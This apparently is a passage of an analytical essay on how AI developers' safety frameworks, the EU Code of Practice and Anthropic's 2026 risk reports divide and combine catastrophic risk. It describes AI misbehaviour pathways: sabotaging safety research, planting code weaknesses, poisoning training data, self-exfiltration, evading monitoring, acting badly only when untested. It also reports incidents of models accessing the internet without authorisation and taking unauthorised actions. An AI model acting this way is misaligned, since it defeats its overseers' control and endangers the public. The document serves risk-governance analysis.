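Other replies keep a cut-off but don't base it on probability alone. Terje Aven and a co-author defended the de minimis principle as useful in practice, and Stefánsson and Lundgren replied in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (2022). Requiring strong knowledge before ignoring a risk would prevent some careless uses of the principle, but it wouldn't fix the factory's reasoning, because the factory knows the probabilities exactly.

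Martin Smith proposed ignoring risks that are sufficiently abnormal instead of sufficiently improbable. This handles the factory case better because no resident's death would be more abnormal than another's, however many residents there are. But a decision-maker might then ignore an abnormal risk while counting a less probable one that is more normal. Lundgren and Stefánsson give three arguments against the proposal in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* (2023).

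Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* proposes a more modest rule of rounding a probability down to zero only when the evidence is too coarse to give it a definite value. The factory couldn't use this rule, because one in two million is a definite value. But the rule doesn't justify ignoring a tiny probability that is known exactly, such as the chance of a long run of heads, so it leaves some of the original puzzles unsolved. Splitting a group into its members may also still get around the rule when the evidence about the whole group is good but the evidence about each member is poor.

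## AI safety frameworks, 2023 to 2025: limits set category by category

AI developers' safety frameworks divide catastrophic risk into a few categories and, for each one, describe the model capabilities that would require the company to add safeguards. Unlike de minimis rules and per-threat limits, these frameworks mostly don't need a probability for each risk.

Anthropic and OpenAI published the first frameworks in 2023, following a proposal for "responsible scaling policies" from METR, a group that evaluates AI models. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, more companies promised to publish one, and twelve had done so by late 2025. The companies also borrowed from each other. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the criteria for choosing categories come partly from Meta, and the internal reports resemble Anthropic's. This may help explain why their categories are so alike.

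### How a category threshold works

OpenAI starts with a threat model, picks the capabilities that would make the threat real, and tests each new frontier model for them. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it can give novices meaningfully more help in making a known weapon than the tools available in 2021 could. OpenAI may then release it only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological threat from start to finish without human help. OpenAI would halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

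Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* follow the same pattern:

| Framework | Categories with thresholds | What puts a model over a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattack; AI self-improvement | It has a listed capability, at the High or Critical level |
| Google, version 3.1, April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment | It has capabilities that could lead to severe harm without safeguards or, in two categories, to lesser but still significant harm |
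| Meta, version 2 | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattack; loss of control | It would contribute substantially to a listed threat scenario |

Anthropic also used capability tiers. It released version 3 of its framework in February 2026 and has reworded some thresholds and begun to rate separate pathways in its risk reports.

Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was rewriting its framework after a model called Astra came close to the Critical threshold for cyberattack. In the 2025 version, OpenAI had said to expect an update before any model got that far. Two weeks after Constantin's report, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold.

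### No limit on the total

Neither OpenAI nor Google sets a limit on total risk. Google considers a model acceptable if it reaches none of the listed capability levels. If a model reaches one, Google asks whether safeguards have reduced the risk at that level to an acceptable amount. OpenAI does much the same for each of its thresholds. Neither company describes a later step that combines the categories. Meta's thresholds also depend on individual threat scenarios.

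A model could therefore be just below every threshold and still pass, like the chemical site that scores 0.9 on all three of its sums. Google has a reasonable defence, because it defines a critical level as the minimum set of capabilities a model needs to cause severe harm by one of the main foreseeable routes. If a model below that level can't contribute to severe harm, its risk in each of the four categories is close to zero, and so is the total.

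Dangerous capabilities usually increase gradually. A model slightly below a framework's capability level for biological weapons might still sometimes help some people build them. Google partly conceded this in April 2026, when it added a lower set of "tracked" levels for significant but less than severe harm. It has set these levels for weapons and for misalignment, and may add others.

Splitting also works differently when the limit is a capability, because listing a capability twice doesn't halve it. A company can instead replace one broad threshold with several narrow ones. A model with moderate abilities in every part might then cross none of the narrow thresholds, even though it would have crossed the broad one. The company can also write a threshold that requires a model to do two things instead of either one. OpenAI's thresholds mostly use "or", which makes them easier to reach and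 therefore stricter.

### The case for separate categories

There are good practical reasons to keep the categories apart. To judge biological risk, OpenAI tests whether a model can help with five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to its release, and may add laboratory studies. These tests and studies are of little use for judging the risk of cyberattacks. For automated AI research, Google can look at how much AI has sped up its own engineers, because it doesn't expect anyone else to try harder at this than it does. For misuse, it has to assume that attackers may put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than its testers did.

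Safeguards also differ by category, so an engineer couldn't tell from a single overall threshold which ones to build. Refusing dangerous requests and restricting access to vetted users may stop a malicious person, but they do little about a model that causes harm on its own. For that risk, OpenAI lists other measures, such as monitoring the model's actions and limiting its permissions. Google recommends stronger protection against theft for models that can automate AI research than for models that can help with cyberattacks, partly because it expects defenders to adapt to the attacks.

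The harder objection is that there may be no credible total. Koessler and colleagues recommended in 2024 that companies set risk limits, use them to choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds, because risk is much harder to estimate than capability. A company can test whether a model troubleshoots a laboratory procedure correctly, but it has to guess how many people will attempt an attack next year. Adding up four such guesses may make the total seem more reliable than it is.

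This is a strong argument against basing a release decision on total risk alone, but a weak one against having a total. Threats can require separate evidence and safeguards without requiring separate limits. Nuclear analysts, for example, study accident sequences separately and still add up the results.

The categories also affect each other. OpenAI notes that a model with strong cyber skills and the ability to act alone for long periods could get around monitoring, and so compromise OpenAI's ability to "track and mitigate all other risks". Google calls automated AI research a factor in several routes to severe harm. If the biology team assumes that the monitoring works, but the cyber team has only shown that it probably works, the assessment of biological risk may leave out that doubt.

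### What OpenAI moved in April 2025

OpenAI changed its list of categories in April 2025. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* described the result as a "sharper focus" on the risks that matter most. The company now tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- It is plausible, meaning that someone can identify a causal path to severe harm.
- It is measurable with tests of the model.
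- It is severe.
- It is new, so that nobody could cause the same harm with the tools of about 2021.
- The harm is immediate or can't be remedied.

Capabilities that fall short of these criteria but could still contribute to severe harm can become "research categories". OpenAI studies these but sets no High or Critical threshold for them. The main changes were:

| Threat | Before | After | OpenAI's reason |
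|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Tracked | Outside the framework | Doesn't meet the criteria; many of the problems need solutions across society |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | Research category | Nobody can study nuclear weapons development fully without classified information |
| AI self-improvement | Part of "model autonomy" | Tracked | A distinct risk that needs its own tests and may be impossible to reverse |
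| Long-range autonomy; self-replication | Part of "model autonomy" | Research categories | The threat models aren't mature enough |

OpenAI split a category and moved some of the parts to where no thresholds apply. Both changes could have been made in good faith, since self-improvement and self-replication require different tests, and keeping a threshold that nobody can measure may achieve little.

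Under the "measurable" criterion, a threat can still lose its threshold because it is difficult to test for, however dangerous it is. OpenAI did attach conditional responses to some research categories. For instance, it requires a report on safeguards against misalignment if a model has a High capability in any tracked category and can also act alone over long periods.

The choice of category also determines which safeguards apply. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, points out that cyber is the only tracked category that triggers safeguards against misalignment, and raises the concern that the cyber thresholds are poorly set. Much of the protection against a model acting on its own therefore depends on the cyber threshold.

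#### The argument over persuasion

OpenAI's new approach to persuasion drew the most criticism. The company would no longer test models for persuasion under the framework before releasing them. It said it would instead deal with the problem through its usage rules, which restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating misuse after release.

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports three criticisms of the change. Oren Etzioni, who founded a group that fights AI-manipulated media, called it a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming, and wondered whether OpenAI was chasing revenue. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on AI ethics, said the change ignored context, because persuasion can be far more dangerous to children or to people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies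 dropping risks from their guidelines just as their models seemed to be "inching up" on those risks.

Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe was more neutral and thought OpenAI might be treating persuasion as a matter for regulation and usage rules. An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who asked not to be named, found the change reasonable. He said persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and is a vaguer risk than help with a chemical weapon.

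The researcher's point about testing is reasonable, and persuasion doesn't fit easily within OpenAI's definition of severe harm, since a model that swung an election might not directly kill anyone or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But OpenAI didn't explain which of its five criteria persuasion fails to meet. A threshold can also stop a model's release, which monitoring afterward can't do.

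None of this establishes a motive. A model that failed the old persuasion threshold and was released under the new rules would be evidence that the move changed a decision, but none of the critics in the article named such a model.

### What companies say they will tolerate

A capability threshold implies some view about how much risk is acceptable. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) looked for that view in the twelve frameworks published after the Seoul summit, scoring each on 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most of the team works at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management.

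A framework scores 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 25% for partial coverage, 50% for moderate coverage with important gaps, and 100% for exemplary treatment, with a few steps in between. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers each scored part of the list, and two more checked all the scores for consistency.

Anthropic came first overall with 34%, OpenAI second with 33%, and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion from its rivals would have scored 54%. Stated risk tolerance was among the weakest areas. Meta led with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. The individual criteria show what was missing:

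| Criterion | Best score | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Describes the unacceptable outcome in each category | Meta, 75% | OpenAI and xAI 50%; four companies below 25% |
| States a tolerance as severity combined with probability | Meta, OpenAI and Magic, 10% | None stated one |
| Seeks outside guidance on the tolerance | Google DeepMind, 10% | Almost all 0% |
| Shows that thresholds and safeguards keep risk within the tolerance | Google DeepMind, 50% | OpenAI and Meta 25%; six companies at 10% or below |

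Companies often describe the disaster they want to prevent, but not how likely they would allow it to be. xAI, for example, named more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse. A limit on risk requires a probability, and none of the twelve frameworks gave one, so none of them could contain a numerical limit on total risk.

The scoring criteria describe an ideal that no AI company was close to meeting, and a framework earns points for mentioning a practice, whether or not the practice is any good. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. Several frameworks have changed since they were scored. For instance, Google's 2026 version sets acceptance criteria for misalignment, which its earlier version did not.

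A company could get full marks for describing a risk tolerance in each domain and still set no limit on the total risk across domains, so meeting the criterion wouldn't solve the problem of splitting.

#### Risk compared with other companies

Some companies also judge a model by how much risk it adds to that from models competitors have already released. Anthropic's 2025 framework allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival had developed the same dangerous capability without equivalent protection, on the ground that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Google considers whether other public models have similar capabilities and weaker safeguards.

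The reasoning is sound if the models are substitutes, because someone who can already get instructions from one chatbot gains little from a second. It fails if every new model adds a small, real risk, perhaps because each has different weak spots. Suppose five companies each add a risk of 0.05% a year, and each compares only its own addition with a limit of 0.1%. All five pass, but the public faces a total added risk of 0.25% a year. The risk is split among developers, even though no company has split its own list of threats. Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could weaken collectively in this way.

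OpenAI attaches more conditions than most. It must rigorously confirm that the rival has released such a model, publicly admit that it is lowering its own safeguards, keep them stronger than the rival's, and judge that the change doesn't "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". The last condition limits how much the change can add to overall risk, but it doesn't cap the total, which the rival's release has already raised.

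### The EU Code's "overall systemic risk"

The EU went further in July 2025, when the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which applies to the most capable models, lists four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks.

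Measure 4.1 sets out how a signatory decides whether a model's risks are acceptable:

1. For each identified risk, it defines measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, with at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. It may use other criteria only for risks outside the four on the list.
2. It describes how it will use these to judge whether each risk "and the overall systemic risk" are acceptable.
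3. It justifies why that method ensures that both are acceptable.
4. It applies the criteria to each risk with a safety margin, which allows for errors in testing, improvements in the model and failures of safeguards.

If the answer is no, the signatory may not proceed with the model until it has reduced the risk. This rule is the closest any of these documents comes to a limit on total risk. A company that follows it properly has to do more than show that every category passes.

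However, the Code leaves it to the signatory to define "overall systemic risk", set a limit for it, and decide how to combine the categories. It accepts estimates such as "moderate" or "unlikely", which can't be added together. It also lets the signatory choose how many scenarios to write for each risk.

The fourth step is also ambiguous. It tells signatories to apply the criteria to each risk to decide whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. The better reading is that signatories must judge the overall risk separately, since otherwise mentioning it would add nothing. The Code's instruction to interpret it in light of its purpose supports this reading, as does its recognition that one systemic risk can trigger another. But the wording also gives some support to a company that concludes the overall risk is acceptable because each individual risk is, the same inference that Menon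 and colleagues found in claims about ALARP.

#### OpenAI's response

In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in response to the Code. The document serves as the public summary of OpenAI's framework for the EU and as its framework under a Californian law on frontier AI. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

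OpenAI's summary describes a review of the tiers in each category, with safety margins, and then a decision about whether to accept the remaining risk. It doesn't mention a separate judgement on the overall systemic risk. OpenAI may make one in the fuller version that it has to give the EU's AI Office, so the omission doesn't show that the company breaks the Code. But outsiders can't check how OpenAI moves from finding the risk in each category acceptable to finding the overall risk acceptable. Google's framework has the same gap, because it bases decisions on individual capability levels and states no test for the levels together.

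OpenAI's governance framework covers harmful manipulation, a year after the company removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. The governance framework sets no tiers for this risk, and OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. Measure 4.1 of the EU Code of Practice requires tiers for all four listed risks, so the public summary falls short of the Code on this point. Google has defined a level for manipulation, which it also calls exploratory, and this suggests that at least a rough threshold is possible. OpenAI maintains that monitoring after release is a better way to deal with manipulation than testing before release.

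The governance framework also makes it possible to split harm by incident. Its examples of severe harm include more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, "arising from a single incident". Twenty attacks that each killed 40 people would kill 800 in total, but none would meet the figure for deaths. The wording allows OpenAI to count such a series as severe harm but doesn't require it to.

### Small steps between releases

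Companies update their models often, so they need a rule for when an update requires a new assessment. A rule that compares each release only with the one before it can miss a large rise in capability that is split across several releases. Suppose a model scores 50 on a test of dangerous capabilities, the threshold is 80, and the company reassesses only when a release scores at least 10 points higher than the previous one. Eight updates that each add 4 points would take the model to 82, past the threshold, without triggering a reassessment.

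Google avoids this by comparing a new version with the last one that had a full assessment. In the example, that would prompt new assessments at 62 and 74. The model could still cross 80 before the next assessment, so Google also sets an "alert threshold" below each critical level as a buffer. The second half of its rule has a loophole, because a rise in capability leads to a full assessment only if Google believes the rise could undermine the case for the model's safety.

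Meta uses a similar baseline for computing power, publishing a new report if an update uses substantially more than the last version with a published report. It gives no baseline for changes that "materially increase capabilities".

OpenAI's rule is harder to classify. Its framework covers any deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that its existing safeguards don't address. This is a good rule because the threshold stays the same however many steps a model takes to reach it. But the framework covers incremental updates only if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", and it doesn't state the baseline for measuring the increase. A model fine-tuned from one that was below the High threshold ordinarily needs no extra safety measures. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the company had stopped requiring tests of fine-tuned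 models, though he said he was glad to see the framework updated. What counts as a new frontier model also matters. According to Goldman and Kahn, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report the same week as the update, on the ground that it wasn't a new frontier model.

#### Can the EU Code's reference models form a chain?

The Code reduces a signatory's duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". For example, the signatory can skip independent outside evaluations and some of the six-monthly updates to its report.

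An older model can serve as the reference if the company released it before the Code came out, or if it has completed the full assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its report. The company must also know the model well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm.
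- Its scores on relevant tests are no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin of error.
- There is no known difference that would materially increase the risk.

The second condition has an exception. A company may disregard "minor increases in capabilities" that cause no material increase in risk.

Suppose each of the same eight updates adds 4 points, an increase the company regards as minor. Outside evaluators tested model A, which scores 50. Model B scores 54 and qualifies by comparison with A. If B can then be the reference for C, C for D, and so on, the eighth successor scores 82 even though no outside evaluator has examined it.

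Whether the Code allows this depends on whether B has "completed" the full assessment, since B is exempt from parts of it. If an assessment without those parts counts as complete, B can become a reference model and the chain can continue. If it doesn't, C has to be compared with A, where the gap is 8 points and harder to call minor. The Code doesn't settle this directly, but one passage favours the stricter reading. If a reference model loses its status, the company must find another or complete the "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the assessment for any model that relied on it, which implies that those parts were still outstanding.

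Two other rules limit this problem. Every model in the chain must still pass Measure 4.1, whose tiers are fixed, so the company itself should notice when a model crosses 80. Each comparison also needs a safety margin wide enough to account for uncertainty, but the margin applies to one comparison at a time and would not by itself reveal a long series of small rises.

The Code's definitions make this worse. "Model" generally means all the versions that together create the risk, which aggregates risk across versions, but in comparisons between models it means a single version. The chain can also begin with a model that nobody assessed under the Code, because any model already on the market in July 2025 can qualify as a reference.

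OpenAI's summary loosens a related rule. The European Commission's text lets a company skip a six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (such as its access to tools) "have not changed" since the last report. OpenAI says it will skip the update if capabilities "have not materially changed", and doesn't mention propensities or affordances. Small changes can therefore build up between reports, although OpenAI still measures them from the last report, not the last release.

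The AI Office could close the gap in the reference-model rules by requiring companies to compare each new model with the last one that outside evaluators tested. In the example, B would still qualify with its 4 points, but the company would have to count all 32 points for the eighth successor.

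## Anthropic's risk reports, 2025 and 2026: eight pathways and an overall rating

Anthropic has published a series of reports that try to estimate how much risk remains after a company adds safeguards, which a capability threshold doesn't show. The reports are the fullest available example of a developer dividing catastrophic AI risk into pathways. Nothing in them shows that Anthropic split a threat so that each part would pass its risk limit, but they help test how much an outsider can check.

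The series began in October 2025 with a pilot report, which used evidence up to 20 August. Anthropic showed METR the passages it had cut from the public version. Two reports followed in February 2026. The *Sabotage Risk Report* covered one model, Claude Opus 4.6, while the *Risk Report* (2026) covered all of Anthropic's models and four kinds of catastrophe. The *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, covered a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. The second full report came out on 14 August and runs to 186 pages.

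The February report rated four threats:

| Threat | What could happen | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | A model misuses its access inside an organisation and makes a later catastrophe more likely | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research | AI speeds up research so much that it upsets the balance of power, or people lose control of AI | Very low |
| Known weapons | Individuals or small groups with few resources use AI to get chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
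| Novel weapons | Better-resourced teams use AI to create weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

### The eight pathways

Anthropic divides the first threat, which it now calls misalignment, into eight pathways. A misaligned model might:

1. do deliberately poor work across much of the company's safety research;
2. undermine particular pieces of safety research;
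3. hide weaknesses in code for a later misaligned model to use;
4. tamper with the training data of future models;
5. copy itself out of the company's systems and operate on its own;
6. keep running inside the company's systems without permission;
7. undermine research at other major AI developers;
8. undermine decisions in major governments.

The list and its scope have changed between reports:

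| | February 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathways | All eight | The first six | All eight |
| Honest mistakes by the model | Included | Excluded | Excluded |
| Rating | Very low but not negligible | Very low, but higher than for previous models | Low |

Anthropic dropped the last two pathways in April because only a small set of outside customers could use Mythos Preview. It restored both in August, after releasing a model from the next generation for general use. Readers can trace this change and see that the reason for dropping them no longer applied.

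The change in how the reports treat honest mistakes is harder to follow. In February the sabotage threat included models that "make more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations". The April report excluded honest mistakes, and none of the other three threats obviously covers them. The new wording may only have brought the scope into line with the analysis, since most of the February argument was about whether Opus 4.6 had dangerous goals. But a model that ruins a safety experiment by accident can do as much damage as one that does so on purpose. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on the August report by the blogger thezvi, objects that recent failures at OpenAI did most of their harm incidentally, including harm to a training pipeline. Anthropic still counts the unintended side effects of misaligned actions, which might cover some of those failures.

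### How the pathways lead to a rating

Unlike the developer in the biological example, who compared each line with a limit, Anthropic sets no limit for a single pathway. It mostly starts with general judgements and applies them to the individual pathways, a method the April report explains most clearly. To cause harm by any pathway, Mythos Preview would have to attempt it and then succeed. Anthropic therefore judged how likely the model was to attempt such a thing and how likely its own monitoring and security were to fail. It applied both judgements to each pathway in turn, and then gave an overall rating.

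A developer gains nothing by splitting a pathway under this method, because evidence suggesting that Mythos Preview had dangerous goals would count against every pathway, however many there were. The drawback is that the verdicts on the pathways are not independent. Six reassuring verdicts rest largely on the same two judgements, so a mistake in either judgement would affect all of them.

The February argument was similar. Anthropic claimed that its training methods were unlikely to give a model dangerous goals, that its tests had found none in Opus 4.6, and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests. Anthropic didn't consider any of these claims sufficient on its own. It added that the model's limited ability to plan in secret would make ambitious harm very difficult while the safeguards were in place.

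The August report also has a separate argument for each pathway, but thezvi finds that these mostly follow from the general arguments. What they add can be weak. On hidden weaknesses in code, for example, Anthropic says that mitigation "should be possible" and that it would invest the necessary resources if required, and thezvi asks for a firm commitment that states when that would be.

### The August breakdown

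In August Anthropic set out its reasoning as a formula. It defined misalignment risk as the total catastrophic harm to expect from misaligned behaviour, after subtracting whatever its safeguards prevent, and divided this into three parts:

total risk = covered risk + uncovered risk + engineered risk

Covered risk comes from misalignment that arises naturally and does harm through one of the eight pathways. Uncovered risk comes from misalignment that also arises naturally but does harm through some other pathway. Engineered risk comes from misalignment that a person or another AI model planted.

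Anthropic then divided covered risk by the kind of misalignment behind it. Known misalignment is any that the company has reason to think exists. Unknown misalignment can be pervasive, meaning that it would appear in a wide range of situations, or context-dependent, meaning that it would appear only in some. For each kind,

risk = chance that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards miss

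These formulas are true by definition, so they can't be wrong, but they are only as good as the values that go into them. Anthropic's values are verbal:

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it occurs | Harm if it occurs | Share that safeguards miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low | No separate rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low, for chance and harm combined | (combined) | Low |

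The distinction between the last two kinds is less reassuring than it looks because, as thezvi points out, the context that triggers misalignment could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it. Such a model would be misaligned in only some situations, but they would be the ones where its actions have real consequences.

#### The shared assumption

Most of the values in the table depend on Anthropic's Claim 1, that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities" (the ability to defeat the oversight that the company uses to study and control them). If the claim is true, the absence of warning signs is good evidence that nothing is badly wrong. Severe misalignment is more likely if the claim is false, and the safeguards are also more likely to miss it. Anthropic acknowledges in the report that many of its other claims would then fail.

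This matters because the formula multiplies the values together. Anthropic gives no numbers, so the ones below are invented. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Claim 1 is false:

| | Claim 1 is true (90%) | Claim 1 is false (10%) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of severe hidden misalignment | 1% | 20% | 2.9% |
| Share of the harm that safeguards miss | 10% | 90% | 18% |
| The two multiplied | 0.1% | 18% | 1.89% |

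Estimating the two values separately and multiplying the averages would give 2.9% × 18%, or about 0.52%. The right answer is 1.89%, more than three times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the case where Claim 1 is false. The example of the badly tightened studs has the same problem, with a careless mechanic instead of a failure of oversight.

The formula still works if the analyst uses the share of harm that the safeguards would miss when misalignment has occurred, which in the example is 65%, not 18%. thezvi makes the same objection to Anthropic's claim that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent harm from unknown pervasive misalignment, because if such misalignment exists, Anthropic has already failed to notice it and so probably hasn't prevented the harm. Anthropic makes that claim with little confidence and relies more on the argument that pervasive misalignment is very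 unlikely.

The same commentary describes an evaluation in which Claude models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and broke into real websites in three cases. Anthropic discovered this only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back through its records. The episode doesn't refute Claim 1, because the models weren't necessarily hiding anything, but it does make the absence of observed problems weaker evidence that none occurred.

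### Pathways that nobody listed

Anthropic's reports have an entry for other pathways, unlike most of the hazard lists that Clemens described. In February that entry took up about a page, after some ten pages on the eight named pathways. In April the company called its list "sufficiently representative" of the risks it meant to cover. In August it turned this into a formal claim that the risk from pathways not on the list is low. Anthropic's argument is essentially that it looked hard for pathways, found these eight, and has a good case against each.

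This argument is stronger for evidence that a model is unlikely to attempt serious harm, which applies even to pathways that nobody has thought of, than for evidence that safeguards would stop the harm. Engineers tend to build safeguards against the dangers on their list, so the safeguards may not work against others. thezvi compares the eight pathways to test questions that the developer saw in advance, and passing those reveals little about how it would do on a new one. The fault-tree experiments are another reason to doubt a low rating for whatever the list leaves out.

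Anthropic's weapons analysis shows how this can happen. The company runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 until April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test the models. About 50,000 people had access. The February report rated the risk from known weapons during this period, but it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

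Anthropic later used another of its models to search the contractors' messages, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises in which testers deliberately looked for weaknesses. Staff read those 62, plus 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company therefore considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. Even so, it corrected its February rating for this threat to "low", and it now rightly considers other unknown problems of the same kind more likely.

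### From four ratings to one decision

The four threats in the February report also need combining. Anthropic wrote in its summary that "risks are low for each of our priority threat models" and concluded, with this in mind, that its work so far passed a cost-benefit test for society. This is close to the inference that Menon and colleagues found in ALARP claims, where a company calls a system acceptable because each hazard is acceptable. The overall assessment takes up less than one page of a report that runs to more than 100 pages.

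Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, requires both a rating for each threat and "an overall risk assessment". It doesn't explain how to derive the assessment from the ratings or set a limit on total risk, which is the same gap left by the EU Code's requirement on overall systemic risk. The chief executive and a designated officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the benefits justify the risk. The overall rating for misalignment therefore rests on a stated argument, while the overall rating across the four threats is a separate judgement.

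Adding up the risks from the four threats would be difficult even if each had a number, because one threat affects another. Anthropic treats sabotage as a priority if it could raise the chance of a later global catastrophe by half or more. An increase of half adds one percentage point if the chance would otherwise be 2%, and five points if it would otherwise be 10%. The danger from sabotage therefore grows with the danger from automated research, and a team that rates the two separately could miss this.

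The February report also handles the splitting of risk among developers well. For each threat, Anthropic says it assesses both the risk its models add to the risk from other developers and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. Under the second measure, each of the five companies in the earlier example would have to consider the combined risk of 0.25%, not only its own 0.05%. The policy still lets Anthropic justify a decision partly by the risk its own models add, but if that argument plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

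### Ratings that moved

In August Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web, Anthropic cited "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations". These probably include the incidents described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In three of them, Claude models got into real computer systems because an outside company had misconfigured a test environment. In another, the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

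Anthropic added that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low", and that it had raised the rating to reflect uncertainty. A "very low" rating is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own formula, which adds up harms. Anthropic rated engineered risk as "low", and a sum of harms can't be smaller than one of its parts, so the total must be at least "low". thezvi noticed this inconsistency. It disappears if Anthropic uses "low" more loosely in its claims than in its ratings, but readers can't tell whether it does, because the reports don't define the bands precisely.

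The labels are inconsistent in other places too. In June Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its Mythos 5 documentation from "low" to "very low", to match a later section. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a cybersecurity blog, says the rating for automated research stayed at "low", although it was "very low" in the February report. Either the rating rose or the blogger used "low" loosely, as Anthropic did when it summed up all four February ratings.

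### From "significantly help" to "functionally substitute"

Anthropic also changed the criteria for two of its thresholds. The novel weapons threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" people who might build such weapons. Since 26 May 2026 it has covered models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to building them. In practice, a model would have to let a well-resourced team do what the team could otherwise do only by recruiting one of a few hundred leading specialists.

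Anthropic explains in its changelog that it changed the wording to "better track the threat model of concern". This reason has some merit, because the old wording could cover almost anything. Even a good textbook might significantly help an expert team. With the new wording, evaluators can at least ask whether a team would still need the specialist. The new threshold also looks stricter in one respect. It covers weapons with consequences "comparable to or worse than" those of COVID-19, while the February report described the threat as damage far beyond that.

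But the change affects the verdict. According to The Next Web, the August report states that Anthropic's models may give the relevant people significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. "Significant uplift" is very close to the old threshold's "significantly help", so the same models might well have crossed that one. The threshold for known weapons concerns people with basic technical training, so a model that greatly helps an expert team without replacing its missing specialist can now fall short of both thresholds.

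Crossing the threshold would commit Anthropic to extending its existing protections to more uses, identifying the most worrying pathways and advising policymakers on them, but it wouldn't stop a release. Anthropic can also do any of this voluntarily, and it rates the novel-weapons threat whether or not a model crosses the threshold. However, thezvi objects that replacing scarce experts is a reasonable main scenario but shouldn't be the only one, and also argues that a company should need much stronger reasons to loosen a rule when a decision under that rule is pending.

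None of this shows why Anthropic made the change. But there is a named group of models whose status plausibly depends on the new wording, and the critics of OpenAI's move on persuasion couldn't point to one. The changelog dates every revision, so readers can check this.

#### The threshold for automated research

The second change took effect on 8 July, a week before the period covered by the August report ended. A model crosses the automated-research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also crossed if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if a normal year makes AI development nine times more effective, a doubled year makes it 81 times more effective.

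The July revision addressed a case where AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, so overall progress stays level. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because it wants to detect the start of runaway acceleration. The choice is defensible, but automation can have a large effect that doesn't appear in overall progress until the other factors stop offsetting it.

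In August the company judged that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It was less sure of this than before. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* quotes it as saying that its most concrete tests no longer capture improvements in its models. On a newer test, in which models diagnose problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved, its strongest internal model scored 62.8%. The company thinks a model that could replace its researchers would score about 85%.

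### What outside reviewers examined

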